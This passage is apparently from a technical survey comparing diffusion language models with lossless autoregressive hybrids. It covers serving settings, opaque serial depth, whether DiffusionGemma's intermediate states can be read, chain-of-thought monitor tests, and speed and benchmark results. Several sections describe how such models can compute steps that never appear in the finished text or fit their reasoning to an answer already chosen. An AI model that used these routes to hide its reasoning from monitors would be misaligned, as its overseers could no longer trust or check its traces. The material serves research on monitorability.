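Sahoo and colleagues suggest another reason to turn off the check. Reasoning models usually spend more computation on a problem by writing more tokens. Uno could instead run more denoising steps on the same block, even more steps than the block has tokens. They argue that if the result became better than AR text, operators should disable verification, because verification would hold the output to the AR model's level. They leave this to future work.

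Zorel and colleagues partly tested this by running Uno with one, two and four steps and raising λ as far as 1. The extra steps brought almost no benefit. However, the blocks had 16 tokens, so even four steps were far fewer than Sahoo and colleagues had in mind, and Uno's adapters were trained to draft in a single step. The four-step maths runs at λ = 0.8 and λ = 1 were also incomplete.

If the idea worked, it would matter a great deal for monitoring the trace, because the model could reason more without writing more down. Its opaque serial depth would also grow, unless people could read the intermediate canvases.

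### One set of weights, several kinds of text

Whether a hybrid is lossless can therefore depend on a serving setting. Uno's frozen AR weights preserve Qwen3-8B's distribution only if the sampler uses them as an exact check:

| Weights | Serving setting | Distribution of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Uno added to Qwen3-8B | Exact check | The original Qwen3-8B's |
| Uno added to Qwen3-8B | Mixture with λ = 0.25 | Between Qwen3-8B and the drafter at each token |
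| Uno added to Qwen3-8B | No check | The diffusion sampler's |

Nemotron's operator can similarly choose between self-speculation and diffusion mode. Fu and colleagues also describe a verifier that mixes the autoregressive and diffusion predictions, which would allow settings between the two modes, but they report no tests of it.

Zorel and colleagues propose matching the setting to each request's difficulty and tolerance for error, or adjusting it while the server runs. A monitoring team would then need a log of the acceptance rule, the leniency and the number of denoising steps for every text.

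Published results can leave out the same information. FLARE, a diffusion model fine-tuned from Qwen3.5-9B, can sample with or without loss relative to its AR target, but according to Sahoo and colleagues, the FLARE paper doesn't specify which kind of sampling produced its scores.

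## Can the reasoning of a converted block diffusion model still be read?

DiffusionGemma runs without an autoregressive check, so its users read the output of the diffusion process directly. The text looks like ordinary reasoning in English, and each canvas of 256 tokens is final before the model starts the next. But the model may refine a canvas up to 48 times, and some of what it passes between denoising steps isn't text. How much a reader can learn about its reasoning depends on what those intermediate states contain and how much of that remains in the finished text.

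### What passes between denoising steps

Each step passes on 256 tokens and 256 vectors, one of each for every position on the canvas.

At each step, Google DeepMind's sampler draws a candidate token for every position and ranks the positions by the entropy of their predicted distributions, a measure of uncertainty. Starting with the most certain position, it keeps candidates as long as the entropies of the positions already kept add up to no more than 0.1. It fills the other positions with random tokens from the vocabulary. The next step repeats the selection from scratch, so a token kept at one step can disappear later.

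The vectors carry the predictions themselves, a technique called self-conditioning. For position i, the model computes

s_i = Σ_v p_i(v) · E(v)

Here p_i(v) is the probability the model has just given token v, and E(v) is that token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input. A small network transforms s_i, and in the next step the model adds the result to the embedding of the token at position i on the canvas.

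Suppose the canvas contains "New", and the model gives "York" a probability of 60% at the next position and "Jersey" 40%. The vector is then 0.6 · E(York) + 0.4 · E(Jersey). With an entropy of 0.67, this position is quite uncertain, so the sampler will usually put a random token there, such as "turnip". Only the vector then preserves the model's guess. In the early steps, when the model is sure of few positions, much of its progress has to pass through the vectors.

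A developer can print the tokens and read them, but the vectors are lists of numbers with no obvious meaning. When the model finishes a canvas, it rereads only the tokens, and it starts the next canvas with random tokens and all the vectors set to zero. A chain of computation that avoids readable text therefore can't extend beyond one canvas.

### How much computation goes unread

Opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through a readable state, quantifies this concern. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define it by treating the network as a circuit. Each gate combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or applies a simple function to one. The depth is the number of gates on the longest path. Adding eight numbers has a depth of three, because a circuit can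 add four pairs at once, then two, then one. Parallel operations therefore add much less depth than operations that have to wait for one another.

The researcher then marks the states that people can read, and only the path between two marked states counts. Many circuits can compute the same function, and finding the shallowest is usually impractical, so published figures are upper bounds.

For a diffusion model, the result depends almost entirely on which states the researcher marks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the intermediate tokens of text diffusion could count as readable, but DiffusionGemma's vectors are a harder case. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, a study from Google DeepMind, calculated the depth both ways for a context of 256,000 tokens:

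| Model | States between denoising steps | Opaque serial depth, upper bound | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | None | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma | Readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma | Opaque, 48 steps | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The largest figure assumes the maximum number of steps. The sampler normally stops after 12 to 16 steps, once the model is confident and its top predictions have stopped changing. Engels and colleagues estimate that the usual depth is about a third of the maximum, which would still be eight to ten times Gemma 4's.

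The absolute figures should be treated with caution, because the program that produced them counts a sorting operation that mixture-of-experts models use only for efficiency. Counting it probably explains why Gemma 4 26B A4B has a higher bound than the larger Gemma 4 31B, at 13,750. But the sorting doesn't explain the 28.6-fold difference, which comes from the repeated denoising steps.

### Can a few words replace each vector?

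Each vector is a mixture of token embeddings, so Engels and colleagues tried to reduce it to its most probable tokens. One version kept only tokens with probabilities above 3%. Suppose the model gives "York" 55%, "Jersey" 30% and "Haven" 10%, and splits the remaining 5% among many other tokens. This version leaves the first three probabilities unchanged and spreads the 5% evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, which erases any pattern in it. The other version kept the eight most probable tokens, whatever their probabilities.

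They applied the restriction at every position and every step, with thinking turned on, and tested the model on programming, competition maths and expert science questions. Scores under either restriction matched those of the unrestricted model, but tighter limits tended to lower them.

The restricted model therefore does just as well on these benchmarks, even though each of its vectors amounts to a short list of words with their probabilities. The unrestricted model might still use the rest of the vector on rare problems or in ways that don't affect a score. An operator who wanted more certainty could serve the restricted version.

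Engels and colleagues also tested whether the short lists make sense. They ran the model on 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and compared the listed tokens with the finished text. They counted a token as explained if it matched a final token within ten positions of its own, or if its embedding was among the 50 closest to one of those tokens. With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of the tokens were explained even in the first steps. The vectors therefore mostly contain guesses about the words that the model is about to write, sometimes in slightly the wrong place.

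Common words pass the test easily, since a comma or "the" will often match something within ten places. The prompts were also ordinary chat prompts, which may not require much hidden reasoning. In later steps, the lists of eight contained many unexplained tokens. By then the model usually gives one token most of the probability, so the other seven are probably noise, but Engels and colleagues couldn't rule out that they carry information.

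In an informal follow-up, other researchers found that under tight limits the model often repeated the same token until it ran out of room. A gentler sampler, with up to 96 steps, higher temperatures and an entropy limit of 0.02, largely stopped this, and the model then performed well even with only its top prediction at each position. The earlier losses therefore seem to have come mostly from the sampler, although the extra steps also gave the model more chances to pass information through the canvas tokens.

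*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, Redwood Research, 2026) sets a stricter standard. It counts a state as readable only if pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable output there and later changes haven't turned that output into a different kind of data. A sum of several token embeddings fed back into the model doesn't qualify, because ordinary text contains nothing like it. Self-conditioning feeds back roughly this kind of sum, so DiffusionGemma's vectors would probably count as opaque, and the model's depth would be closer to the higher figure.

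They also wouldn't accept a shallower model as a substitute just because it gets the same benchmark scores. But their standard lets a developer estimate the risk from a design before training begins, while Engels and colleagues examined what one trained model does. A model can do little opaque reasoning even if its design permits a lot.

### How well a monitor does

Engels and colleagues also tested monitorability directly, using evaluations that OpenAI had released. In some tests, as with GPT-6 Astra, a monitor had to detect the influence of a planted hint or a user's opinion. Here, the monitor read the whole response. In other tests, any solution had to use a certain theorem, and the monitor looked for signs of it. The monitor did about equally well with DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4.

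This comparison covers only six of the 12 datasets. Five were excluded because at least one of the models didn't react enough to the planted change. The sixth excluded dataset removes a chart from a task and checks whether the model responds as if it had read it, but DiffusionGemma never did. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a monitor would catch DiffusionGemma misbehaving.

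DiffusionGemma also wrote shorter chains of thought than Gemma 4 on every test, and Engels and colleagues had no way to equalise the lengths. Longer chains are generally easier to monitor, so this difference probably put DiffusionGemma at a disadvantage.

A more important caveat is that the responses covered many canvases, which the model generates autoregressively. A 4,000-token response, about DiffusionGemma's average with thinking turned on, fills 16 canvases. About 94% of its token pairs are in different canvases and so have a fixed order. The monitor's input was therefore largely left to right. Nobody has shown that the monitor would do as well if all the reasoning fitted on one canvas.

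### The order in which words settle

*Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) recorded when DiffusionGemma's sampler first accepted each word within a canvas, across 600 generations and six kinds of prompt. It measured the rank correlation between acceptance order and position, where 1 means strictly left to right and 0 means the two are unrelated.

The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.60 for maths, code, factual questions and open-ended requests, but −0.04 for JSON, a structured data format. The model can fill in the fixed parts of a JSON record anywhere on the canvas, so starting on the left has little advantage.

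The order is clearer over longer stretches. On maths problems, the correlation was 0.59 for groups of four positions and 0.91 for groups of 64. DiffusionGemma therefore tends to work from the start of the canvas to the end, but it doesn't settle neighbouring words in order. It accepted an average of 25.5 words at once on these problems, and the record can't show any order among them.

The sampler also dropped words after accepting them. Asaria and colleagues counted 4,524 such reversals, and only 220 of the 600 generations had none. They call DiffusionGemma a masked diffusion model, but it uses uniform noise, so a random token replaces a dropped word. The DiffusionGemma technical report cites this study and one by Engels and colleagues as evidence that people can interpret the self-conditioning vectors. But Asaria and colleagues recorded the accepted tokens and their entropies and didn't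 study the vectors.

Engels and colleagues looked more closely at individual canvases. When they asked for a Python function, the model first wrote the function's name and the main loop, then added the variables and comments that come before the loop. When they asked for two sentences on photosynthesis, the model roughly determined the length of its answer before the wording. The first denoising step already predicted almost nothing but padding after about 55 tokens, and the final answer was 50 tokens long.

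### An answer that changes after its reasons appear

In another example, Engels and colleagues asked how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and told the model to answer first and then explain. The squares run from 21² = 441 to 28² = 784, so there are eight. (Including 400 itself would make nine.) The model's predictions developed as follows:

1. At step 3, they were a roughly equal mixture of a one-digit and a two-digit answer, with 12 as the leading two-digit guess.
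2. At step 4, the model had settled on one digit, and its top prediction was 9.
3. Over the next three steps, it worked out the square roots in the explanation further down, and the answer changed to 8 with much higher confidence.

The finished text begins with 8, continues with the correct working, and contains neither 12 nor 9. The answer seems to have come from the working, as in the earlier example where −1 became −15 and then −25. A reader who assumed the model wrote from left to right would conclude instead that it reached the answer first and justified it afterwards.

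Engels and colleagues also saw the model lock in a wrong answer before it had finished the reasoning. This was common when correcting the answer would have changed its number of tokens, because all the words after it would have had to move. The finished text could then contain sound reasoning and an answer that doesn't follow from it.

### A digit that disappears

Engels and colleagues also found a case where the finished text leaves out a step that the model appears to have needed. They asked for a sequence similar to the Fibonacci numbers, in which earlier terms determine each new one, and told the model to replace any 3 in the units place with "Gold". The rule would turn the ordinary Fibonacci numbers 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 into 2, Gold, 5, 8, 1Gold. The model needs the 3 to calculate the 5, but it isn't allowed to leave the 3 in the answer.

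DiffusionGemma sometimes solved this by predicting a 3, using it to work out the later terms, and replacing it with "Gold" once they had settled. An autoregressive model without a separate chain of thought would have to write "Gold" straight away and keep the 3 in its activations. Engels and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger autoregressive model, couldn't do the task without a chain of thought.

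Here the prompt explains the missing digit, so a reader can easily restore it. But the model could use and erase an intermediate step in the same way when neither the prompt nor the answer reveals it. The canvas would then serve as a chain of thought that the user never sees. Engels and colleagues present this as a case study and don't estimate how often it happens. The replacement also sometimes failed, with "Gold" never rising above second or third place in the predictions.

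### Second choices can affect the answer

These examples involve words that were once the model's top prediction. The follow-up researchers looked for cases where the model also uses its second or third choice, which appears only in the self-conditioning vector.

They first asked DiffusionGemma to pick a letter and then write the letter three places later. It usually answered G and J. Partway through denoising, they raised the probability of H at the first position but left G as the top prediction. One step later, the second letter changed from J to K, which is three places after H, so the model had calculated with a letter that wasn't its top prediction.

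Raising several letters at once made the probabilities of all the matching answers rise together more often than chance would predict, so the model can do this sum for several letters in parallel. There was no significant effect when the task was to multiply instead of add. One explanation is that moving three places is a linear operation on the model's internal representation of letters, so a mixture of letters turns into the matching mixture of answers.

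In that test, the researchers had inserted the extra letters themselves. To find out whether the model uses second choices on its own, they asked it for a palindrome made of whole words. For the first few steps, its top prediction was "All leaves fall when leaves fall all", which isn't a palindrome. Meanwhile, the probability of a correct answer, "All for one and one for all", grew from almost nothing until that phrase became the top prediction. When the researchers removed the correct phrase from the predictions before it got that far, the switch didn't happen.

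So the vectors affect some answers, and a record of top predictions alone would show the palindrome changing without showing what led to the change. But in both cases the researchers could read the alternatives as ordinary letters and words. They found no sign that the model uses the vectors for complex reasoning that people can't interpret.

### Answers that come before their reasons

A diffusion model can also choose an answer first and then fill in the reasoning above it. To test for this, the follow-up researchers replaced some of the written reasoning with random tokens, kept those tokens fixed through every denoising step, and checked whether the answer changed. They used trick questions, counting tasks, hard arithmetic and problems with several linked steps.

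The answer tended to survive the damage on easier problems but changed more often on harder ones. In normal runs, the model settled the answer to easier problems before it finished the reasoning, and the answer to harder problems only after the reasoning had settled.

This fits the argument that models need to reason in text only when a task is hard. AR models have a similar weakness. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research on their activations showing that they often commit to an answer early and write much of the remaining reasoning for show. But DiffusionGemma can also fit its reasons to an answer that is already on the canvas.

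The position of an answer on a canvas is therefore weak evidence of how the model reached it. In the squares example, the answer comes first in the text but depended on the working below it. In an easy problem, the model may settle on the answer before the working, even when the answer comes last.

### What might not carry over to other models

Engels and colleagues stress that their results depend on how Google DeepMind built and trained DiffusionGemma. Self-conditioning mixes token embeddings, so the vectors start out close to something people can read. A model that passed its raw hidden states between steps would lack this advantage. Extensive reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers could also make the intermediate states harder to interpret, even with the same architecture.

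A model with a larger canvas would also have fewer boundaries to keep its reasoning in reading order.

Some evidence comes from the models' hidden states rather than their text. The follow-up researchers trained simple classifiers to detect 56 concepts in Gemma 4's hidden states, and most of the classifiers still worked on DiffusionGemma. Directions in the hidden states that steer Gemma 4 towards a concept, such as happiness, largely worked too. The two models' hidden states grew less alike in the later layers, but a developer with monitoring tools of this kind might be able to keep using them after the conversion.

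### What a record of the denoising steps would recover

An operator can save the intermediate states, but it matters which ones. The canvas tokens alone make a poor record because the sampler fills uncertain positions with random tokens. If one of these happens to be an alarming word, a monitor might report a thought that the model never had. The model's predictions are a better record:

| What the operator saves | What it adds to the finished text | What it leaves out |
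|---|---|---|
| Canvas tokens from each step | Words that the sampler accepted and later dropped | Guesses at uncertain positions |
| Top prediction at each position and step | The 9 before the 8, the 3 before "Gold", and when each word settled | Second choices, such as H in the letter task |
| All predictions above 3% | Most of the serious alternatives | Which alternatives belong together |

These earlier predictions feed into the later ones, so, unlike the rejected drafts of a lossless hybrid, they are part of the computation that produced the answer.

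A record might also contain correct answers that the finished text has lost. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes earlier research in which diffusion models often reached the right answer partway through and then overwrote it. Other research found that the right answer can often be identified halfway through. Entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, can also help show which answers are correct. When Asaria and colleagues divided maths answers into thirds by the model's uncertainty as it accepted each word, all the answers in the most certain third were correct, compared with 62% in the least certain. On factual questions, certainty didn't predict correctness.

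Reading the whole record takes much more work than reading the answer. At 12 steps per canvas, the top predictions for a 4,000-token answer come to about 48,000 tokens, and listing the alternatives adds more. An operator could save only the changes, or save the random seed and rerun the generation if a question came up. But the rerun might not match exactly, because rounding can change which tokens the sampler accepts.

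Even a complete record doesn't show which guesses belong together. In the "New Angeles" example, the separate word probabilities are the same whether the model is choosing between two real cities or hasn't connected the words yet. Engels and colleagues saw alternatives overlap like this when the model was choosing between a one-digit and a two-digit answer, but those alternatives differed mainly in spacing. They found no convincing case of the model holding two sentences with very different meanings at once.

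A record also doesn't show why a prediction changed. In the squares example, the 9 became an 8 after the square roots appeared. That order suggests that the roots caused the change, but something else on the canvas might have, because every position can draw on all of it. To find out, a researcher would have to rerun the step with the roots altered, much as the follow-up researchers did with the letters and the palindrome. The computation inside each step is also hidden, as it is in an AR model.

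Engels and colleagues haven't tested whether a monitor does better when it can read the intermediate predictions, but they think it might. They also think diffusion models could even be easier to monitor than similar AR models, whose rejected alternatives usually don't appear in the text.

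## Are the lossless hybrids fast enough to remove the reason for leaving left-to-right generation?

Developers give up left-to-right generation mainly for speed, so they have less reason to do so if a lossless hybrid is fast enough. Whether one is depends largely on how many requests share a GPU. For a single user, DiffusionGemma, which outputs text without an AR check, is faster than the lossless hybrids in the comparisons below. With many concurrent requests, the lossless hybrids, which keep the reference model's quality, produce more text.

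### One user at a time

Google DeepMind reports that DiffusionGemma produces about 20 tokens per forward pass, compared with 3 to 6 for speculative decoding with eight-token drafts, and writes about 1,500 tokens a second on one H100 GPU. In its tests, DiffusionGemma was also faster than all the Gemma 4 models running with multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding. The comparison is useful because DiffusionGemma started as a Gemma 4 model, although it scores lower than that model on every benchmark.

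DiffusionGemma gains 20 tokens per pass, but it is less than 20 times as fast as Gemma 4 because its passes take longer. Gemma 4 26B A4B sends each token through only a few of its 128 expert subnetworks, so a pass for one user reads about 3.8 billion weights. DiffusionGemma's 256 positions choose their experts separately and probably use nearly all of them, so a pass would read about 25 billion weights, or 6.5 times as many. If each pass spent all its time reading weights, DiffusionGemma would be about three times as fast as Gemma 4.

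Sahoo and colleagues compared several systems on one H200 GPU, using 1,024 input tokens and 8,192 output tokens per request. They first measured each system's average tokens per pass on benchmarks, then timed it at that rate. Fixing the length stops a system from looking fast because it writes short answers. In the table, the last column is the speed divided by the tokens per pass:

| System | Tokens per forward pass | Tokens per second, one request | Passes per second |
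|---|---|---|---|
| Uno's AR model alone | 1 | 176 | 176 |
| Uno | 2.7 | 383 | 142 |
| Nemotron, 14 billion parameters | 5.4 | 290 | 54 |
| DiffusionGemma | 17.6 | 836 | 48 |

Nemotron produced twice as many tokens per pass as Uno but generated text more slowly, partly because it is larger. DiffusionGemma produced 6.5 times as many tokens per pass as Uno but was only 2.2 times as fast.

The difference between Sahoo and colleagues' 836 tokens a second and Google DeepMind's 1,500 probably comes mostly from number formats. Google DeepMind used 8-bit numbers, which it says typically make generation about 1.5 times as fast, while Sahoo and colleagues used 16-bit numbers and measured slightly fewer tokens per pass. Adjusting for both would raise 836 to about 1,430.

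Uno was 2.2 times as fast as its own AR model for one request, and the version built on Qwen3-8B was 2.5 times as fast as Qwen3-8B itself. The paper's abstract claims speed-ups of up to three times, including at the largest batch size, but the tables don't support that.

DFlash's developers had reported a lossless speed-up of 5.15 times for Qwen3-8B on grade-school maths, but Sahoo and colleagues measured 2.1 times for the same pair of models. A major reason is that Sahoo and colleagues let Qwen reason at length before answering. DFlash gained an average of 2.74 tokens per cycle with thinking on and 5.10 with it off. But turning thinking off lowered accuracy from 76.4% to 55.4%, so the faster setting is a poor choice for hard problems.

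The test may understate DFlash's speed. This drafter's model card recommends turning thinking off, while Uno's adapters were trained on reasoning problems. With a drafter trained on reasoning traces, DFlash's developers reported a speed-up of about 3.9 times at temperature 1. If that held on the H200, Qwen3-8B would write nearly 700 tokens a second to DiffusionGemma's 836, a much smaller single-user gap than the one in the table.

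Fu and colleagues report that self-speculation made the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron up to 3.3 times as fast as its AR mode for one request on NVIDIA's GB200. With optimised GPU code, the speed-up was nearly four times, and the model generated 1,015 tokens a second. On the smaller RTX Pro 6000, the speed-up was 3.46 times with 8-bit weights and 2.35 times with 4-bit weights, though the 4-bit version was still faster, at 525 tokens a second against 277 for the 8-bit version. Smaller weights take less time to read, so plain AR decoding runs faster and the GPU has less idle time for drafting.

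These tests used text that suits Nemotron's drafter. On maths, code, reasoning and multilingual prompts, the model got 8.69 tokens per cycle, compared with 6.82 across all 11 benchmark categories. Fu and colleagues also limited answers to 1,024 tokens to avoid repetition and hallucinations, so the results don't show how fast the model would write a long reasoning trace.

### Many requests at once

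A large batch uses the arithmetic units that are idle when a GPU serves one user, so each extra position competes with other requests. The cost depends on how many positions the network processes for each token it finally keeps:

positions per final token = positions per pass / tokens per pass

Plain AR decoding processes one token position for each token it generates. The settings and average yields in Sahoo and colleagues' tests imply about two positions per token for Uno with four-token blocks, about six for Nemotron with 32-token blocks, and about 15 for DiffusionGemma with its 256-token canvas. DiffusionGemma therefore generates many tokens per pass but does much more arithmetic for each one.

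The lossless methods can use shorter drafts when the server is busy. Sahoo and colleagues measured the total tokens per second for Qwen3-8B with different numbers of concurrent requests. The table gives the best setting for each method:

| Concurrent requests | AR alone | EAGLE-3 | DFlash | Uno | Uno's speed-up over AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 176 | 289 | 369 | 445 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 653 | 906 | 1,296 | 1,420 | 2.2 |
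| 16 | 1,933 | 2,429 | 3,315 | 3,814 | 2.0 |
| 64 | 3,662 | 4,944 | 5,351 | 5,733 | 1.6 |

With 64 requests, all three methods were still faster than plain AR decoding when they used blocks of four or eight tokens, and four worked best. Checking a tree of up to 60 alternatives raised Uno's tokens per cycle from 3.9 with four-token blocks to 6.1, and its speed on one request from 305 to 435 tokens a second. But with 64 requests, the tree produced only 2,004 tokens a second in total, much less than AR decoding alone. DFlash with 16-token blocks was also slightly slower than AR decoding at that load.

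Long texts help to explain why drafting still saves time with 64 requests. All the requests can share one reading of the weights, but each has its own key-value cache. The AR model that Sahoo and colleagues trained for Uno has 36 layers with eight key-value heads of 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, the keys and values for one token take about 0.15 megabytes:

36 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 bytes = 147,456 bytes

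By the end of an answer, a request has 9,216 tokens and its cache is about 1.4 gigabytes. The caches of 64 such requests total about 87 gigabytes, nearly five times the size of the weights. Generating several tokens per cycle means reading these caches less often. With short prompts and answers, the caches would be smaller, so the advantage at this batch size would probably be smaller too.

Sahoo and colleagues report a 1.5-times speed-up for the model they trained themselves, from 3,577 to 5,255 tokens a second with 64 requests. On the same GPU, Nemotron reached at most 2,794 and DiffusionGemma 1,136. DiffusionGemma's highest total speed was only 1.4 times its speed for one request, so most of the speed an additional user received was taken from the other users.

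The number of positions per token doesn't fully explain the difference in speed. DiffusionGemma was slower than the 14-billion-parameter Nemotron, even though it uses far fewer weights for each position and so should do less total arithmetic per token. Reading many experts' weights, managing a large canvas and differences in software may explain some of the gap.

### Do the diffusion models fall behind their own AR bases?

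Sahoo and colleagues also claim, citing the developers' reports, that Nemotron and DiffusionGemma are slower than their AR base models at large batch sizes. Fu and colleagues' report partly supports the claim about Nemotron. They recommend AR mode when a server has many concurrent requests, and self-speculation when it has few. But the speed-ups they quote are for single requests, and they don't state in the text at what batch size AR mode becomes faster.

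Google DeepMind explains that batching already gives AR models acceptable throughput when there are many requests, and that diffusion helps by using arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle. DiffusionGemma's advantage should therefore shrink as the batch grows, which makes the claim that it falls behind Gemma 4 plausible. But the 1,500 tokens a second is a single-request speed. Sahoo and colleagues' speed comparison shows that DiffusionGemma gains little from batching, but not that it falls behind Gemma 4, which the comparison doesn't include.

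Their comparison with Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion model from Inception Labs, is weaker. They say Uno's maximum total throughput is about 4.6 times Mercury 2's, even though Mercury 2 runs on faster GPUs. The Mercury 2 figures, 769 tokens a second for one request and 1,154 for a batch of ten, come from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Uno was handling 64 requests on a dedicated GPU, whereas a commercial server may also have been serving other customers during the test.

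If 1,154 tokens a second is the total for ten requests, it is also oddly low, only 1.5 times the speed of a single request. If it is instead the speed of each request, the total would be about 11,500, more than twice Uno's. The figures therefore don't establish which system has the higher capacity.

### Benchmark scores and the cost of diffusion

Sahoo and colleagues found large differences in quality as well. They ran the two open diffusion models themselves and took Mercury 2's scores from Artificial Analysis:

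| Benchmark | Uno, 8B | DiffusionGemma, 26B | Nemotron, 14B | Mercury 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 68.4 | 18.7 | 0.8 | Not given |
| Customer service with tools (τ²-Bench Telecom) | 90.1 | 68.1 | 14.3 | 71 |
| Reasoning over long documents (AA-LCR) | 68.0 | 19.7 | 7.3 | 36 |
| Expert science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 77.1 | 70.7 | 40.4 | 77 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2026) | 86.3 | 70.7 | 46.7 | Not given |
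| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 95.4 | 95.1 | 93.1 | Not given |

There is no obvious sign that Sahoo and colleagues ran the competing models badly. Google DeepMind reported scores of 73.2 on GPQA Diamond and 69.1 on AIME 2026 for DiffusionGemma, close to the ones here. Nemotron's developers reported 92.0 on GSM8K for the 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 93.1 here. But Sahoo and colleagues chose the comparison for their own system, and the models differ in too many ways for it to show how much accuracy is lost to diffusion.

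Uno's AR weights were trained on about 23 trillion tokens, with contexts of up to 512,000 tokens. The developers then used reinforcement learning to train specialist models for maths, code, tool use and web search, and merged them into one model. Nemotron's chat version had only supervised fine-tuning, on texts of up to about 16,000 tokens. In these tests it could write at most 8,192 tokens per answer, while Uno and DiffusionGemma could write 131,072. Repairing a large program requires long contexts and repeated tool use, so these differences alone could give Nemotron a very low score on SWE-bench.

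DiffusionGemma is built on yet another base model, and its reinforcement learning also aimed to cut the number of denoising steps. With thinking on, it scored about nine points lower than Gemma 4 on average, and that difference includes the effect of all the extra training. A 50-point gap between DiffusionGemma and Uno on one coding benchmark is therefore weak evidence about diffusion itself.

SDAR and Uno both start from the AR model Qwen3-8B, so comparing them removes at least one difference. SDAR converts the model to block diffusion, while Uno is lossless and keeps the original weights. In Sahoo and colleagues' tests, SDAR scored 75.6 on HumanEval and 10.0 on AIME 2024, yielding 2.8 tokens per pass on both. Uno scored higher, at 94.8 and 76.7, and yielded more tokens per pass, at 3.7 and 4.0. But SDAR's conversion included further training on other data, so even this comparison can't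 separate the effect of diffusion from that of the training.

Nemotron allows a closer comparison because one set of weights can run in several modes. In Fu and colleagues' tests of the 8-billion-parameter model, diffusion mode and self-speculation had nearly equal average scores, but diffusion mode produced 2.57 tokens per pass and self-speculation produced 5.99. Both modes use almost the same network, so tokens per pass is a better guide to speed here than across different systems. Self-speculation, which keeps the AR check, was therefore much faster at nearly the same accuracy. DiffusionGemma is fastest when serving one request at a time because its developers trained it to finish a 256-token canvas in about 12 steps, which Nemotron's diffusion mode can't match.

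### Why long reasoning increases the demand for speed

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before the user sees an answer. At the single-request speeds in the H200 test, 8,192 tokens take about 47 seconds with Uno's AR model alone, 21 seconds with Uno and 10 seconds with DiffusionGemma. An agent that calls a model many times in sequence would repeat that wait at each step.

The length of the answer matters as much as the speed. With thinking on, DiffusionGemma's answers are a little over half as long as Gemma 4's. Sahoo and colleagues rightly fix the length when measuring how fast a system generates tokens. But a user cares about the time to a correct answer, which a model can also reduce by reasoning less.

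Reinforcement learning adds to the demand for fast generation because the model has to write many trial answers, called rollouts. Sahoo and colleagues generated 28.9 billion tokens while training Uno's maths specialist. Generating that many would take about 2,200 GPU-hours at the highest throughput they measured for the AR model alone, compared with about 1,500 at Uno's highest throughput.

Uno reportedly made the whole training process up to 40% faster. The gains were largest for maths and code, and smaller for tool use and web search, where the model spent much of the time waiting for tools. Detailed results are to appear in a later version of the paper, so the 40% figure still lacks published support.

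The figure is plausible if generation takes up most of the training time. If generation accounts for a share g of the original time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

1 / (1 − g + g/s)

With a generation speed-up of s = 1.5, a 40% overall gain requires generation's share of the total time, g, to be about 0.86. If generation took only half the total time, the gain would be 20%. The average speed-up may also have been greater than 1.5, because a few long answers often finish after the rest of the batch, when the GPU has spare capacity again.

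An exact acceptance rule is particularly useful for reinforcement learning, because standard methods either assume that the rollouts come from the model being trained or correct for the difference. A lossless hybrid speeds up the rollouts without changing their distribution, so developers can keep their existing methods. Sahoo and colleagues point out that diffusion models need substantial changes to these methods, and that diffusion rollouts become slower at large batch sizes.

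Reinforcement learning can make diffusion models faster in another way. Google DeepMind found that its combined training kept making DiffusionGemma more confident even after rewards stopped rising, so the model needed fewer and fewer denoising steps. Generating rollouts during training still takes compute, but that may be worthwhile for a model that many people will later use.

### What people already use

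Both approaches have reached real users. DeepSeek has used the DSpark drafter on live traffic, and the speed-up it measured there is stronger evidence than a benchmark on random inputs, because real requests vary in length and the server has to adapt as they arrive.

Mercury 2 is available commercially, and Google DeepMind measured its speed through the public OpenRouter service, so customers can already choose a diffusion model for speed. Its availability doesn't show how many do, or whether Mercury 2 is cheaper to run than an AR model with a lossless drafter.

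Google DeepMind released DiffusionGemma with open weights and calls it experimental. In its report, the company mentions early applications in multilingual speech recognition and interactive drafting of radiology reports, both of which benefit from quick responses. Sahoo and colleagues have released models and code for running Uno, and Fu and colleagues have done the same for Nemotron. Both releases support SGLang, a program for serving language models, which makes production use easier but doesn't show that any company has adopted either system.

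### Where each approach has the advantage

Uno may overtake DiffusionGemma at quite a small number of simultaneous requests. In the H200 tests, DiffusionGemma never produced more than 1,136 tokens a second in total, while Uno built on Qwen3-8B produced 803 with two requests and 1,420 with four. So DiffusionGemma is probably faster with one or two requests, and Uno is faster with four. Other hardware, number formats or models could move the crossover considerably.

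Unchecked diffusion is therefore most attractive on a personal computer, or in a service that reserves a GPU for very few users and needs immediate responses. It is also more attractive when the tasks are easy enough that it loses little accuracy. DiffusionGemma lost the most accuracy relative to Gemma 4 on hard tasks, so a user with hard problems may prefer to wait longer for a more accurate answer.

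A lossless hybrid suits a shared server better, especially with long contexts. It is also the natural choice for a developer who wants to speed up reinforcement learning or keep the behaviour of an AR model they have already tested. Very large batches of short requests may leave little idle capacity for even a lossless hybrid to use, so plain AR decoding may be faster.

A single agent may also need this kind of server. Sahoo and colleagues argue that one user's task can start several agents at once, each calling tools and retrying failed steps. A company with one customer might then have dozens of simultaneous requests. But if each agent has to wait for the previous one to finish, single-request speed matters again.

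The balance could change if samplers came closer to the speed that Nemotron's diffusion mode could reach without an AR check. At present, an operator can use long drafts when the server is lightly loaded and short ones when it is busy, without changing the reference model's distribution. An operator running DiffusionGemma could switch the model to AR mode under heavy load, as Google DeepMind suggests, but users would then get text from a different distribution.
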